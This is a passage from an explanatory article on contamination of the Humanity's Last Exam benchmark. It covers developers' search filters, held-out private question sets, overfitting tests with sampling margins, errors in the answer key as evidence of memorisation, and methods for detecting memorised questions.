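Han and colleagues recommend that developers publish their filters and, for open systems, their complete search logs, as they did with their own. Outsiders can then look for leaks that the developer missed. However, the logs contain questions and sometimes answers, and Han and colleagues warn that sharing them can spread the exam further.

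### What developers disclose

Of the 39 systems in the full-set table of Zoom's leaderboard in July 2026, 29 had a badge for filtering, including every listed model from Anthropic, Google, Meta and Moonshot AI. OpenAI's first deep research agent had no badge, but its later models had one. Zoom found no mention of filtering for the listed systems from xAI, DeepSeek, Xiaomi or Thinking Machines.

A badge can refer to an earlier version of the system. Zoom warns that a system without a badge may still have used a filter, and that blocking Hugging Face alone is not enough.

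Filters with the same label can differ a lot. According to LLM Reference, Meta blocked four sites for Muse Spark 1.1: Hugging Face, Kaggle, Papers with Code and LMSYS. That is a small fraction of Anthropic's list, and it leaves out GitHub, web archives and the Hugging Face mirrors.

Missing information matters most when tools raise a score by an unusually large amount. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 gained 17.3 points from tools. It would have gained 10.3 if tools had corrected 18% of its wrong answers, as they did for Grok 4 and Mythos Preview. Leaks would have to supply about 175 correct answers to explain the 7-point difference, compared with about 13 in the Perplexity tests. Leaks are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though a newer agent with no filter could find more of them than Perplexity's agent did.

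Developers could settle such cases most simply by running the same model with and without the filter and publishing both scores. None of these developers has done so for HLE. Anthropic's correction for Opus 4.6 comes closest, but it covers only the three cases that the first check missed. The system cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 describe the review but omit the number of answers Anthropic regraded.

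## Held-out questions and signs of training on the exam

Blocklists and transcript reviews deal with answers that a model finds during the test. They can't catch answers that it learned in training, which can raise its score even without tools.

### How the exam gets into training data

A developer's web crawler can collect whole copies of HLE and also fragments, such as example questions in articles or search logs that researchers have published. Filtering out the official copy doesn't remove these fragments. Developers may also commission practice questions in the style of the exam, which they can do without copying any answers.

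Access to the questions doesn't guarantee a high score. The *Nature* paper lists models separately if they came out after the exam, and one of them, Claude 4 Sonnet, got only 7.8%, about the same as the older o1. Listing them separately is no longer much use, because every current model came out after the exam.

A model may not learn the answer to a question from seeing it once. *Hubble* (2025) describes models whose training data deliberately included test questions, some many times. On one test, accuracy rose on questions that appeared more than 16 times. On another, made up of pairs of nearly identical questions, training on one question in a pair did not help with the other. Larger models may need fewer repetitions. If HLE works the same way, memorising its public questions should raise a model's score on those questions but do little for its score on unseen ones.

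### The two private sets

The organisers have two sets of unpublished questions that could reveal such a difference. One is the original private set, which Scale Labs describes as equal to the public questions in quality and difficulty. The organisers built the other after the release, when they reopened submissions, received thousands more questions and reviewed them by hand. They plan to use it in future evaluations.

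The organisers planned periodic checks, but in late November 2026 Scale's leaderboard page still carried a notice that it reported no model results on the private set, as did a version last updated in August 2025. The page also doesn't give the number of private questions. The organisers may have run the checks without publishing the results.

### How the overfitting test works

Scale AI ran a similar check in 2024, when its researchers wrote GSM1k, about 1,000 new arithmetic word problems designed to match the public test GSM8k. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

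For HLE, the test would have four steps:

1. Run the model without tools on the public and private questions, with the same prompt, settings and grader.
2. Subtract the private score from the public score.
3. Check whether the gap is larger than the sampling margin.
4. Compare the gap with those of other models, since a difference in difficulty between the sets should affect all of them.

Suppose the private set had 500 questions and a model scored about 50% on both sets. The 95% margin on the difference would be

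$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2500}+\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.048$$

or about 5 points either way. The test could easily miss a smaller gap.

A lot of memorisation can go undetected within that margin. If a model could solve half the questions unaided and had also memorised a random tenth of the public answers, those 250 answers would add only 5 points to its score, because it would have got half of them right anyway. Even with unlimited private questions, the margin would be about 2 points, because the public set is itself a sample.

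GPT-4o and o1 predate the exam, so they can't have trained on either the public or the held-out questions. Such models would normally be the best check on whether the two sets are equally hard, but these two score so low on HLE that their results would show little about a difference in difficulty. The organisers would have to rely on expert ratings or on comparisons between newer models, all of which may have seen the public questions.

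### Other reasons for a gap, or for none

The public questions have probably had more of their errors removed, because outsiders could report mistakes in them until March 2025 but could never do so for the private ones. If 15% of the public reference answers and 25% of the private ones were wrong, a model that solved 60% of the sound questions and got no marks on the faulty ones would score 51% on the public set and 45% on the private set. The 6-point gap would look like overfitting, even though the model had memorised nothing.

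The sets could also differ in difficulty despite the organisers' efforts. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, allows for this when it verifies outside submissions. It accepts a gap of up to 10 points between public and unpublished tasks on ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier. The limit is 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, whose sets match more closely, and 15 on ARC-AGI-3, where the public tasks are harder. Interpreting a gap between HLE's public and held-out scores would require a similar allowance.

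A model can also get better at a test's format without creating a gap between its scores on public and held-out questions. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from the previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. There, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor and roughly tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Ning thought this was consistent with training on similar puzzles. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning, and Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by less than on ARC-AGI-3.

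Practice on thousands of similar questions could likewise raise a model's public and private HLE scores together. The private set would correctly show that the model had not memorised the public answers, but some of the gain might not carry over to other expert work.

### Keeping private questions private

Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. The tester can withhold the reference answers, but a developer that kept the questions could hire experts to answer them. Web search can expose the questions further, because a model may put parts of a private question into its queries. ARC Prize leaves web search off for this reason.

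ARC Prize also bars developers from keeping any data from its tests. In June 2026, Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under those terms. The refusal did not last, since ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2.

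Even with such agreements, ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak over time, so it calls this set "semi-private" and releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. It also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a narrowing gap may mean that models are learning the semi-private tasks too. After many rounds of testing, a small gap on HLE could likewise mean either that models had not trained on the public questions or that they had also learned the held-out ones. HLE's organisers could avoid leaking questions to the developers of models with downloadable weights by running those models on the organisers' own computers.

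### What HLE-Rolling costs the check

Moving some harder held-out questions into HLE-Rolling in September 2026 made that version more useful for testing strong models, but it weakened the private check.

Questions that researchers can download are no longer private, so fewer remain for the check. If the private set shrank from 500 questions to 300, the margin in the earlier example would grow from 4.8 points to 6.0. Scale Labs does not say how many questions left the private set.

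Removing harder questions from the private set raises private scores and narrows the gap between public and private results. A model that had memorised public answers would then look less overfitted than it was. The organisers could correct for this by leaving equally hard public questions out of the comparison.

A model whose training ended before September 2026 should not have seen the newly released questions, unless they leaked during earlier testing. Researchers could compare its score on them with its score on older questions of similar difficulty to look for signs of training on the exam, but this test will stop working as new models train on more recent data.

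### Wrong reference answers as evidence

Errors in the answer key are another way to check for memorisation, because a model that has memorised the key should repeat them. One HLE question describes a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the muscles that move the eye. The original answer placed the damage in the reticular formation, but the correct location is the midbrain. A model that gives the original answer may have memorised it or may have made the same mistake as the question's author.

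In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions, found 668 sound, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many repairs affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards the score. To measure the effect on scores, the researchers tested models on the original and revised versions of text-only questions whose wording or answer they had changed.

| Model | Original version | Corrected version | Gain (points) |
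|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 29.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 30.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | 48.2% | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 14.2% | 48.5% | 34.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8.3% | 43.1% | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 39.6 |

These results are strong evidence that the models had not memorised most of the answer key. Gemini 3 Pro's overall score implies that it got about 48% of the unchanged questions right, compared with 19% of the faulty ones. A model that mostly repeated memorised answers would have scored about the same on both.

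The results are consistent with a moderate amount of memorisation. Opus 4.6 matched the original answers to 20% of the faulty questions. In the extreme case that it had memorised a random fifth of the whole answer key and attempted the rest without memorisation, its score without the memorised answers would have been about 24% instead of 39%. The true effect is probably much smaller, because a model can match a wrong answer by making the same mistake. Some of the original answers were also right, and only the wording of the question was faulty.

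Changes to the wording also make the gains harder to interpret. A model may do better on a corrected question because the new version adds a missing condition, and that improvement does not show whether the model had memorised the old answer.

The way Zhai and colleagues found and repaired errors could favour the models too. They ran several strong models on each question and treated widespread disagreement with the reference answer as a reason for expert review. A wrong answer that many models had memorised would not produce such disagreement, so the faulty group may contain too few of these cases. Models also proposed some of the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but where they adopted a model's suggestion, similar models would be more likely to agree with the new answer.

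Experts don't always agree on which answers are wrong, so a model that sticks to a disputed answer may be right. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. When the exam's organisers had several experts review each question in a biology, chemistry and health subset, they found disagreement on about 18% of the questions, or 25% if a single expert's dissent counted as disagreement.

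A better test would use only questions whose wording stayed the same while the answer changed. It would count how often each model gives the exact old answer, especially where that answer is an unusual number or formula that a model is unlikely to reach by accident. The HLE-Verified data records which parts of each question changed, so other researchers could run this test. They would have to do it soon, because the corrected answers are now online too, and a future model could pass by memorising them.

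The models in the table date from early 2026 or before, so the results can't rule out more memorisation in newer ones. Claude Fable 5.1's score without tools is still well below the 84.6% ceiling implied by the disputed reference answers. A score well above that ceiling would suggest a model was reproducing errors in the reference answers.

### Testing directly for memorised text

Researchers can also check whether a model has memorized the questions themselves. *KMMMU* (2026), which introduces a Korean exam for AI models, gives three leading models the first 35% of a question with its image and asks them to write the rest. The test covers only longer questions, because the openings of short ones are often too generic. In a second round, the models also get the exam's name and year as a hint.

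The models usually did not try to reproduce the original text. Gemini 3 Flash tried more often than the others and came somewhat closer. The results gave no strong evidence of memorisation, but a model that declines to continue a question may still have memorised the answer. On HLE, this test would also miss a model that had learned an answer but not the exact wording of its question.

Rewording the questions avoids that problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this with MMLU, the older academic exam. Across six models, accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points when the wording changed, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Some of the fall could come from rewording that made questions less clear.

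Estimates of contamination also depend heavily on the method. The same audit flagged 13.8% of MMLU questions as contaminated under a conservative rule, while a separate test found signs of memorisation on 72.5%. MMLU has been online for years longer than HLE, so neither figure is a good guess for HLE. Subject experts would be needed to reword HLE questions, because a small change to a technical question can change its answer.
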